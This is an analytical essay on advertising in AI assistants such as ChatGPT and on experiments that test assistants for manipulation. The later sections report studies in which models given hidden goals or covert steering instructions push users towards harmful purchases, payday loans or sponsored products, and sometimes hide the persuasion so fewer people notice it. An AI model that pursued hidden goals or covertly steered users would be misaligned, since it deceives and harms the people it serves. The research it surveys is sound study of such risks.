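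Defenders of targeted advertising also say it is useful. Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues, in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*, estimated that winning a new customer would cost Meta's advertisers roughly a third more without data from outside websites, which matters to small shops. That is a good argument for usefulness, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that targeting barely works. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary Facebook users with a small group who had seen no ads for years, and found no detectable difference in how much money people wanted for giving up Facebook. So the ads don't seem to bother people much, though this method can't detect influence that people don't notice.

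Averages can also hide the people who are worst affected. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) reports that a median of 10% of the ads participants saw were ones they found problematic, but some participants saw such ads more than three times as often as the median participant. Older participants saw deceptive ads more often.

Doctorow seems right that Zuboff overstates how far advertisers control anyone. But her objection to taking people's data doesn't depend on whether the ads work, and ads with a small average effect can still have a large effect on a few people. For example, a bookmaker would consider a campaign successful if it brought back one lapsed gambler and had no effect on 99 other people.

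### The comparison, point by point

| | Feed that lives on tracking | Personal AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| How the provider gets data | Mostly by watching behaviour, on its own pages and elsewhere | Mostly from what the user types, plus saved notes and connected accounts |
| What the provider knows | Habits, contacts and purchases, with guesses at the reasons | Plans, worries and reasons in the user's own words, sometimes before the user has decided anything |
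| What developers optimise for | Time spent, clicks and ad sales | Ratings of replies, finished tasks and renewed subscriptions, plus ad sales where there are ads |
| Whether users can see the influence | Labels mark the ads. The ranking is hidden, but users see many posts side by side | Labels may mark the ads. Users can't see what an answer left out |
| How hard it is to leave | Hard, because friends stay behind | Easier, because notes can move, though connections and habits have to be rebuilt |

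One advantage of an assistant is that users can tell it what they want. Facebook has a setting for seeing fewer gambling ads, but nowhere to explain that Saturdays are the hardest day or to ask for help getting through one. An assistant can act on that kind of instruction, and the user can check the result, such as whether the bills went out on time. A provider funded by subscriptions has some reason to care, because a user who gets no help may cancel. OpenAI stated in January 2026 that it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. If that is true throughout training, it is a real difference from a social media feed.

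The case against the assistant starts with how much people tell it. Facebook may record that someone lingered on a football video, while the same person may ask the assistant, "Would £10 on the final really be so bad?" Users also tend to treat the assistant as an adviser, and it typically gives them one answer. A feed that favours one lender still shows its ad among posts from friends and competitors, whereas an assistant can recommend that lender and leave the others out. This risk is realistic. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator's instructions gently steered them towards it.

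Knowing who pays an assistant's provider is only part of finding out whom the assistant serves, because an assistant can fail its user even if nobody has paid for it to do so. According to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026), researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University gave 13 models fictional profiles of users who wanted to book flights. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, recommended flights to wealthy profiles that cost an average of $198 more than those it recommended to low-income ones. Wealthy travellers may well care more about comfort, so the model could have been making a sensible guess, but it would be a bad guess for someone who had asked for the cheapest flight.

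### How ads came to ChatGPT

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, 2026). In January 2026, after internal documents had projected a $14 billion loss, the company announced that it would test ads in the United States. The test began in February for adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. People on more expensive plans see no ads. In May, OpenAI announced in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it would extend the test to Britain and four other countries. The ads reached 31 European countries in August, and OpenAI put the total at 89 countries by October.

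OpenAI described how ChatGPT's ad system works in an engineering post, *Rethinking the ad stack around a new user journey*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) gives the main steps. Suppose the former gambler, who is on the free plan, asks how to make £140 last until the 28th.

1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and, as in the retrieval of old chats, into lists of numbers.
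2. It searches an index of ads for close matches. Separately, a language model interprets the chat and nominates candidates, perhaps a discount supermarket and a firm that lends money.
3. Filters check each candidate for relevance and likely engagement. They also apply OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's targeting and budget, and remove duplicates.
4. An auction picks the winner and sets the price. The language model has no part in this step.
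5. After a last check, which can block an unsuitable or late ad, ChatGPT displays the ad below its reply. Another model writes a neutral line to introduce it.

Advertisers can influence the matching with "context hints", which describe the conversations where their product may be relevant. They also set a maximum bid per click, which OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* recommends starting at $3 to $5. The same help page calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". OpenAI doesn't give the formula there, but in the textbook version each ad's score is its bid times its relevance, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score.

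Suppose the supermarket bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, and the lender bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4. Their scores are 2.4 and 2.0, so the supermarket wins and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50 if the user clicks. Relevance protects the user to some extent, because the highest bidder doesn't always win. But relevance here only means a good match between ad and conversation. A loan is highly relevant to someone short of money, whether or not it is good for them, and the lender would win this auction by bidding $7.

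### What the separation of ads from answers covers

OpenAI tells users that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter its replies. The separation is partly practical, since it stops a fault in the ad system from delaying an answer. Outside evidence fits OpenAI's claim. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found that in 96% of placements, the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. SE Ranking had no obvious motive to understate how often advertisers were cited, because it sells tools to marketers, who would want to know if an ad bought them a mention. However, a company can still benefit from an answer that doesn't cite it.

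The separation also runs in only one direction, because the conversation determines the ads even though the ads may have no effect on the conversation. If OpenAI trained its main model to ask more questions about what people plan to buy, ad sales would probably rise without any advertiser influencing a reply. There is no public evidence that it has done so. Ruling it out would require knowing what the developers reward in training, which is also the evidence Klenk's test for manipulation requires.

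Ads inside the answer would be much harder for users to deal with. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), researchers built a chatbot that wove ads into its replies. Once participants learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive and trusted the replies less. ChatGPT's current ads are easier to recognise because a label and a visible gap set them apart from the answer.

A newer format narrows that gap. In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which it introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with the advertiser's sponsored agent. The agent openly serves the advertiser, which makes it more honest than a hidden ad. But it opens from within another chat, and users may carry over the trust and frankness they had there. Businesses have good reason to want the format. EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership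 is a glimpse at the future* reports that Smartly, an ad firm, runs something similar on Meta's platforms and says it produces five times the sales of basic ads. Smartly sells the format, so its figure may be too high.

### Which data OpenAI uses, and what the user can change

When ads personalisation is on, the ad system can use earlier chats and saved memories as well as the current conversation. The rules vary by country, with separate arrangements for Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a more restricted version, in which the system uses only the current topic, a rough location and the device type until the user chooses whether to allow personalisation. Users in different countries may start from different defaults, so the setting itself is worth checking.

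| Data | What OpenAI uses it for | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Choosing the ad below a reply | Pay for an ad-free plan or, where the free plan allows it, turn ads off and accept lower usage limits |
| Earlier chats and saved memories | Choosing ads when personalisation is on | Turn ads personalisation off |
| Email addresses, phone numbers and Android advertising IDs that advertisers upload | Finding an advertiser's existing contacts among ChatGPT's users | Sign up with contact details that shops don't have |
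| Cookie IDs and the account's email address | Promoting OpenAI's own products on other sites | Turn off "Marketing Privacy" under Data Controls |

CBS News reported in its account of the American launch that users can turn ads off. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* describes the cookies that OpenAI switched on for free users in spring 2026. OpenAI says it does not share the content of chats in this way.

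The uploaded lists come closest to what Facebook does. The news site 404 Media bought ads in ChatGPT to see how the targeting worked, and Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) summarises the findings. An advertiser uploads contact details, and OpenAI checks which of them belong to ChatGPT users. The advertiser needs at least 25,000 matches to target the people on a list. A large bookmaker could easily supply the details of 25,000 former customers. OpenAI says it usually deletes the files within 24 hours and advertisers cannot see who matched.

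At present it would have no use for them, because OpenAI's policies prohibit gambling ads, according to DeleteMe's *Scam ads in ChatGPT*. This ban is probably the most important fact about ChatGPT ads for the former gambler, but OpenAI can change it. In January OpenAI said that ads would not appear near sensitive topics such as health. By August it allowed some health and finance ads. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) lists four changes to the rules since March. SE Ranking found ads on 29% of its healthcare prompts, but it studied commercial questions, so many of these prompts may have been about choosing a product rather than about an illness.

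Much also depends on what counts as gambling. More than half of the finance ads in SE Ranking's data were for Robinhood, a trading app that in the United States also offers contracts on the results of sports matches. A person who has given up betting could find quick trades in volatile shares just as tempting, and a filter that blocks only bookmakers would still allow ads for such trades.

### Who sees the ads

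*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) presents the best evidence so far, which the three gathered with their colleague Ro Encarnación. They created 91 simulated accounts representing people from areas with different incomes and racial make-ups. The accounts held more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts (Communicate, *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*) and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

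Accounts from poorer areas were more likely to get ads. Each additional $1,000 in median household income multiplied the odds of an ad by 0.98. This effect compounds, so an account from an area with a median income $50,000 higher would have about 0.36 times the odds (0.98 to the power of 50). The researchers found no significant effect of race, but caution that they had too few accounts to draw firm conclusions about it.

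The study does not explain the pattern. Advertisers may be targeting poorer areas, the auction may price some audiences differently, or the simulated conversations may have differed in ways that affected the results. The pattern could have arisen without OpenAI intending it. A similar pattern appeared on TikTok, where the most expensive phone in *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) received the fewest ads. Real users probably differ more than the simulated ones did, because people with money can also buy a plan without ads, while someone paying off gambling debts is more likely to stay on the free one.

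### What one user is worth

On 31 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* that its ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. By October ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, which works out to about 83 cents a year per weekly user. Facebook took in about $45 per monthly user in 2023, the last year for which Meta published the figure. In the United States and Canada, it took in $68 per monthly user in the final quarter alone.

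This calculation understates what ChatGPT earns from each person who can see ads, because many of those 1.2 billion people live where ads had not yet launched or pay for a plan without them. But if only a quarter of them could see ads, the figure would still be just $3.33. Ads also matter little to OpenAI next to subscriptions. One person on the $8 Go plan pays $96 a year, as much as ads bring in from about 115 average users. So OpenAI currently has much more to lose from annoying a subscriber than from disappointing an advertiser.

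The gap does not show that OpenAI is holding back or that pressure from advertisers will stay weak. Facebook's revenue per user was only about $5 in 2011. OpenAI aims to reach $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). That would be $83 per user with today's audience, or about $42 with twice the audience. The lower figure is close to what Facebook makes after two decades. OpenAI may well miss the target, but having set it, the company will look for ways to earn far more from each conversation.

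For now, ChatGPT's ads may not be worth their price. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculates that a click would have to cost about 26 cents to match Google's rate of return, while the one account whose price is known paid $1.72 per click. If shops notice, OpenAI can charge less or make the ads more effective, for example by using more of what it knows about people or by placing ads closer to the moment of decision. In its August announcement, OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT.

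CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, argues in *Advertising Will Change AI* that ads bring in a second customer, and that developers will end up optimising their users for the advertisers' benefit. This describes fairly well what happened to social networks, but AI assistants need not follow them. Advertisers want to be in ChatGPT largely because people trust it, so an assistant that favoured advertisers over its users would damage the trust that attracts advertisers. OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. But trust responds to what users notice, and a gradual bias in the advice would be hard to notice.

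### Other ways to pay, and the cost of leaving

Some subscriptions remove the advertiser, but ChatGPT Go users pay and still see ads. Anthropic has made the absence of ads a selling point. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) quotes its Super Bowl slogan: "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." A provider that depends on subscriptions still wants people to renew, and flattery may achieve that more easily than good advice. It can also change its mind about ads, as OpenAI did. Google said in January that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, as Goldman (2026) notes in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, but it was already showing them in the AI summaries on its search pages.

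Users can also run an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, on their own computer. Then nobody uses the conversation to sell ads or changes the model without warning. But the model still reflects whatever its developer rewarded in training.

Meta, by contrast, has used people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant since December 2025 to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking may get ads for boots. People can opt out only by not using the assistant. Meta left out Britain, the European Union and South Korea at the start, and said it would not target ads using conversations about subjects such as health, religion and politics. Debt and betting were not on the list, though a conversation about addiction might count as health. This use of conversations makes the assistant another source of data for a tracking business and removes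 most of the differences shown in the table above. Meta also offers the encrypted Incognito Chat, so users have to check which product they are using.

A user who dislikes an assistant's terms can leave more easily than they could leave a social network. Someone who quits Facebook loses touch with people who stay, even if they take their data with them. People don't rely on ChatGPT to keep in touch with friends, so the main obstacle to leaving is losing the information it has built up about them. Competitors now help users move this information. Gemini and Claude both have tools that import the old assistant's summary of its user.

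For the former gambler, such a move would carry over the notes but not necessarily the limits. The old assistant might summarise the rule "Never bring up betting" as "User is not interested in betting", which reads like a preference rather than an instruction. A one-day wait built into the old provider's payment software would not transfer. Before relying on the new assistant, the user would need to re-enter the rules, set up the wait again and reconnect the bank. They should also delete the old account, or two companies will hold the note about gambling. Switching takes more work as an assistant takes on more tasks, so users should compare providers before letting an assistant pay their bills.

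### The intention economy as a forecast

Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, of the University of Cambridge, predicted in *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024) that the trade in people's attention would give way to a trade in their intentions. Companies would use language models to draw out and predict people's plans, sell that information to bidders and eventually steer the plans themselves. In one of their illustrations, an assistant recalls that the user has been feeling overworked and offers to book a cinema ticket. The writer Doc Searls had used the phrase "intention economy" years earlier for a much more optimistic idea, a market in which customers announce what they want and sellers compete to provide it. In both versions a machine has information about what someone intends, but they differ in who controls that information.

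Chaudhary and Penn relied heavily on companies' statements and on research into what models could infer, so their 2024 account was a forecast, and part of it has since come true. ChatGPT's ad system turns conversations into queries and auctions the space beneath the reply. An OpenAI executive told AdExchanger that about 20% of questions have direct commercial intent and that many others could have commercial potential. Someone who asks when to visit the Alps isn't shopping yet, but the question could be "predictive of possibilities", which is very close to what Chaudhary and Penn described.

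Selling access to people's intentions is less new than it sounds. For over twenty years, Google has auctioned advertising on searches such as "car insurance", which reveal what a person intends to buy. Conversations also reveal what people are considering before they decide, and their reasons. OpenAI, however, sells advertisers space next to the conversation, not the conversation itself or predictions about named people.

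No one has shown that ChatGPT steers people's plans for whoever pays, which is the remaining part of the forecast. That part would gain support if advertisers got access to predictions about individuals, or if OpenAI began to reward its main model for ad revenue. Users can run a cruder test by asking the same question several times on an account with ads and on one without, then comparing how often the replies suggest spending money. A difference would not prove steering, because the two plans may run different models. But the former gambler would have a good reason to switch if the budgeting assistant on the free plan kept suggesting loans and trading apps when the paid one suggested waiting until the 28th.

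## Testing an assistant for manipulation

A hidden goal is an aim that an assistant pursues in a conversation without telling the user. Users of an ordinary assistant can rarely find out whether it has one, so researchers give an assistant a hidden goal themselves and measure how it affects the people who talk to it.

Suppose they want to know whether a budgeting assistant could talk people who are short of money into a loan. The test might go like this:

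1. Each participant reads about a budget with £140 left until the 28th and rates, from 0 to 100, how good an idea a short-term loan would be. This is the baseline.
2. The researchers split the participants at random. Half talk to an ordinary assistant and half to one with secret instructions to promote the loan.
3. Everyone rates the loan again, and perhaps makes a choice that involves real money.
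4. The researchers compare the changes. If ratings rose by 4 points with the ordinary assistant and by 14 with the other one, the hidden goal added 10 points.
5. Separately, human or AI judges read the transcripts and count manipulative moves, such as false urgency or appeals to guilt.

The ratings measure the assistant's effect on the user, and the count of moves measures its attempts to manipulate. "You have until midnight to get this rate" is such an attempt if the deadline is invented, whether or not the user acts on it. Honest persuasion can also have a large effect. Someone who learns that borrowing £100 would mean repaying £124 may rate the loan 30 points lower without being manipulated. A tester needs both measures, because the ratings alone would count this good advice as manipulation and the count alone would miss any steering that isn't on the list. The EU's ban on manipulative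 AI also depends on actual or likely harm, so a regulator needs evidence of effects.

### An early experiment with hidden goals

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of this kind with 233 people. Some participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful fitness trackers were a suspiciously cheap model that didn't exist, one that cost more than the stated budget, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns and rated them again.

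All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral agent had instructions to give unbiased help. One manipulative agent had a secret scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A second manipulative agent had the same scoring system plus a list of established psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and charm.

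In the emotional problems, participants shifted towards a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the simpler manipulative agent, against 12.8% with the neutral one. Sabour and colleagues express the difference as Cohen's h, a standard measure of the gap between two proportions:

h = 2·arcsin√0.423 − 2·arcsin√0.128 ≈ 1.416 − 0.732 ≈ 0.68

The arcsine gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 1% to 6% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. By the usual rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so 0.68 is fairly large. It amounts to about 30 extra harmful shifts per 100 decisions.

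Harmful shifts were more common in the financial problems, at 61.4% with the simpler manipulative agent and 28.3% with the neutral one, which again gives an h of 0.68. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, which would make h about 0.54.) More than a quarter of the neutral group's decisions got worse even though its agent had no hidden goal, so without that group a tester might have blamed manipulation for all of the 61.4%.

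The list of tactics made almost no difference. The agent that had it produced harmful shifts in 41.5% of emotional cases and 59.6% of financial ones. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to produce these shifts. That slightly overstates the result, because even the simpler agent had instructions to consider the vulnerabilities that went with each user's personality. But the result does suggest that a company could build a manipulative assistant without any expertise in psychology.

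Few participants seem to have noticed the manipulation. Only 13.2% of those who discussed purchases with the simpler manipulative agent, and 8.1% of those who discussed emotional problems with it, mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. The researchers didn't ask about this directly, so more may have been suspicious.

The decisions were hypothetical, and the researchers excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions. Excluding them was a sensible precaution, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about people with a history of addiction, such as the former gambler.

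### Google DeepMind's test of Gemini

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, run at Google DeepMind on the company's own Gemini 3 Pro. The nine studies had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and each concerned public policy, investing or health supplements.

About a third of the participants read static cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to Gemini, which had a covert goal of winning them over to one side but was instructed not to invent facts or deceive them. The researchers call this non-explicit steering. In the explicit version, Gemini had the same kind of goal and was instructed to use specific manipulative tactics. Everyone rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. They could also act on it with real money, for example by investing a small bonus or giving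 up part of it for a trial of a supplement.

The table shows how many people switched sides among those who initially opposed the side that the cards or Gemini favoured. The percentages come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Subject | Static cards | Gemini, non-explicit steering | Gemini, explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investing | 35% | 62% | 65% |
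| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. In the investing studies, 327 people switched under explicit steering and 175 didn't, so the odds of switching were 327 ÷ 175 = 1.87. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 didn't, so the odds were 153 ÷ 282 = 0.54. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.44. The share of people who switched was 65% under steering and 35% with the cards, so switching was less than twice as common under steering, not 3.44 times as common.

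Gemini also strengthened the views of people who already leaned its way. Under explicit steering, the odds ratio compared with the cards was 4.76 for investing and 1.46 for policy, but only 1.04 for health. Under non-explicit steering, it was 0.73 for health, so the cards did better than Gemini. Effects on spending were smaller and statistically significant only for investing, where 60% to 62% of participants who used Gemini staked some of their bonus, against 52% of those who had read the cards.

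Gemini may not be as dangerous on money, or as harmless on health, as its results suggest, because those results depend partly on the cards it was compared with. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups. They strengthened the views of 58% of the people who already leaned their way, compared with 17% for the investing cards, so any chatbot would look more powerful next to the investing cards. Gemini's safety training may also have held it back on health, where participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable.

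Using cards as the control also makes it hard to tell how much of the effect was manipulation. No participants talked to a version of Gemini without a covert goal. Some people may have changed their minds only because they could ask questions and get answers, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy".

Results for participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between Britain and the United States showed no significant difference. Indian participants were more likely to act on their views about policy and health, for example by signing a petition, even though fewer of them had strengthened those views. These comparisons pool the participants who read cards with those who talked to Gemini, so they don't show that Gemini itself was more or less manipulative in India. They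 are still a good reason not to assume that a result from one country holds in another.

### Do manipulative moves predict changed minds?

Akbulut and colleagues had an AI judge check the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulation. The judge found at least one kind in 30.3% of Gemini's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. So the instruction to manipulate more than tripled the share of manipulative replies, but the share of people who switched sides rose only from 46% to 49%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

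People were less likely to come round to Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. Gemini may have appealed to fear or guilt when people were already resisting, so the result doesn't prove that these appeals backfire. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some of these links may be due to chance.

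The count is uncertain because the AI judge makes mistakes. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% on a set that the researchers had selected to include many borderline cases. Users probably need the most help with subtle manipulation, which the judge identified little better than chance.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap between attempts to manipulate people and the effects on them. They had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with versions of GPT-4o that had harmful, beneficial or no hidden goals. They then scored the transcripts with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, and compared the scores with how far people's beliefs had moved. Of the nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the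 size of the change. The correlation was 0.137, which means the rating accounted for less than 2% of the variation.

One reason may be that this comparison counted movement in either direction, so a person who moved away from the advice counted the same as one who moved towards it. Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the starting rating. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, but the predictions were off by about 15 points on average.

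A provider cannot show that its assistant has no influence on people's decisions just by publishing a low count of manipulative moves. A user can also reasonably object to a guilt trip that failed, so a finding of no effect does not make the moves acceptable.

### Testing for a sponsor's influence

To test for commercial bias, researchers ask an assistant the same question with and without a sponsor in its instructions, and compare how often it recommends the sponsor's product. If the product is plainly worse for the user, the sponsored runs are informative even without the comparison. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used such a product, an overpriced flight. *Just Ask for a Table* repeats that test on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of runs on average, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%.

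When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the open models' average fell to 1.0%, and the two OpenAI models' average fell from 53.0% to zero. This protection is unusually easy to use, and anyone can use it. It works less well if every product in the table is bad for the user. In another part of the replication, the models had instructions to promote payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. The OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 runs, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Promoting a payday loan to a former gambler who is short of money is more worrying than promoting an expensive flight.

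The replication also shows how easily such a test can give false reassurance. An early run put the rate of sponsored recommendations at only 4.7%, because the model marking the replies reached its word limit before giving a verdict and the software recorded each blank as "unclear".

These tests don't show whether people follow the recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular eBook readers choose a book from a large catalogue. They picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The study's chatbots ran on five leading models from different companies.

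| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

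The detection score is the average, across participants, of the share of books each person named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Putting the books in a chat had little effect by itself. Most of the effect came from the instruction to persuade, and the labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. Hiding the persuasion made it about a third less successful but roughly halved the detection score, so a company that feared complaints might well choose to hide it.

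It isn't clear that these shoppers lost anything. The sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, and people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as anyone else to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by only about 5 percentage points. The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can steer a choice between similar products, but it doesn't show how well the same methods would sell a bad loan.

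### Spotting advertising inside an answer

Most of the shoppers who failed to spot the promoted books didn't suspect any promotion. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias, but about 80% of the books this group named were sponsored. Software that alerts people to a possible ad might therefore help a good deal.

Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained detectors on about 45,000 replies from AI search engines. Language models had inserted ads into some 14,000 of them. The researchers then varied the style of the ads, as advertisers might to avoid detection, switching between open praise and a passing mention, or between facts and emotional appeals. Detectors trained to find the exact words of an ad mostly still worked after these changes, but simpler ones, which would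 run more easily on a user's own device, did not.

A model had added each of these ads to an otherwise normal reply, so there was always a passage to find. Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbot succeeded in persuading people most often when it had described the other books flatly or with caveats. Software that looks for a promoted product could delete the praise and leave the unfair treatment of its rivals in place. A comparison table helps more here, because it makes the assistant give the same details about every option.

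### Warning people during the conversation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested DISARM, a chat interface that points out manipulation as it happens. They had 488 people seek advice from an agent with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering users towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money. About half used an ordinary chat window. The rest used DISARM, which interrupted them after the agent's third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure. Users who clicked on the reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve.

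People without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points towards the agent's position on a 100-point scale, while those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. People with DISARM also had much less trust in the agent's good intentions, at 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0 for those without it. The two groups differed less in their willingness to act on the agent's advice, so some people apparently saw the manipulation and still planned to do as the agent suggested.

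This is a far better result than Salvi and colleagues got from "Sponsored" labels. DISARM's notes explained what the agent was trying to do and which words it was using to do it, while the labels only marked a product. DISARM's participants also had more reason to resist, because the agent was promoting harmful beliefs rather than a book they might enjoy.

But DISARM had information that ordinary users don't have. The agent wrote down its planned tactic before each reply, and the interface took its tags from that plan. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, it hardly agreed with human annotators. It scored 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two annotators agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.35 to 0.49. A provider could build something like DISARM from its own records, but would have little reason to if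 it had a hidden goal.

Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative agent, so it is unclear whether the warnings would also put people off honest advice. The opening notice might have caused much of the reduction by itself, which would matter because a notice needs no detector.

### What this leaves unknown about ordinary products

The assistants that swayed people most in these experiments had instructions to influence them. The results show what current models can do when a company asks for it, but not how often companies ask. Akbulut and colleagues came closest to testing ordinary use when they ran conversations between Gemini and simulated users. Gemini made a manipulative move in 1.9% of replies when instructed simply to help the user decide, compared with 22.3% under non-explicit steering and 64.5% under explicit steering. The low figure is encouraging, and some of it may be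 the judge's mistakes, but simulated users don't behave quite like people. A product could also acquire a bias in training, for example towards replies that keep people chatting, without anyone writing an instruction, and none of these experiments tested for that.

The stakes were also small. Participants risked at most a bonus of a few dollars, or made choices that had no consequences. People might think harder about their rent money, or might be easier to influence when they are frightened of losing it. Ethics committees rightly won't let researchers push indebted people into real loans, so experiments may never settle this. Providers' records of what users did after getting advice would be better evidence, if outside researchers could study them.

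Each experiment also consisted of a single session, usually with an assistant that had no history with the participant. Shen and colleagues didn't check whether the changes in belief lasted even a day. An assistant with memory may talk to the same person every day for a year. Its user might learn to recognise its habits, as people learn to ignore banner ads, or might come to trust it so much that they accept its suggestion about a loan without checking it.

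## Measuring how much personalisation adds to influence

The experiments with hidden goals showed that an assistant can change people's minds, but not how much of its influence comes from stored information about the person. To measure this, researchers have to compare a model that has someone's data with the same model arguing for the same thing without the data.

Suppose they return to the loan test and split the users into three groups, all of whom talk to an assistant that promotes the loan. Ratings of the loan rise by 10 points when the assistant receives nothing about the user, by 12 when it receives the user's own saved notes, and by 9 when it receives a stranger's notes. Personalisation adds only 2 of the 12 points, because the assistant raises ratings by 10 without any notes.

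The stranger's notes help explain those 2 points. An assistant with notes is usually also told to use them, and that instruction might make it sound more attentive or confident whatever the notes contain. If the stranger's notes had also produced a rise of 12 points, the facts about the user would have contributed nothing.

Results can be badly misleading when a study has no comparison group for whom the chatbot lacks personal data. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) gives the example of Lin and colleagues, who ran three experiments on political persuasion in which the chatbot always had the participant's preferences. Looking back over the results, they identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. They then ran a fourth experiment that included people who got ordinary answers, and found no significant difference between personalised and ordinary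 answers.

### A debate experiment and a much larger one

The most famous figures come from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

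The odds of agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher with a GPT-4 that had the six facts than with a human who didn't. Salvi and colleagues also express this as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, list the two figures as if they were separate findings, but they are the same one. Odds that are 81.2% higher are 1.812 times as high. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 therefore comes out ahead 1.812 times for every time the human does, which is 1.812 times out of 2.812:

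1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644

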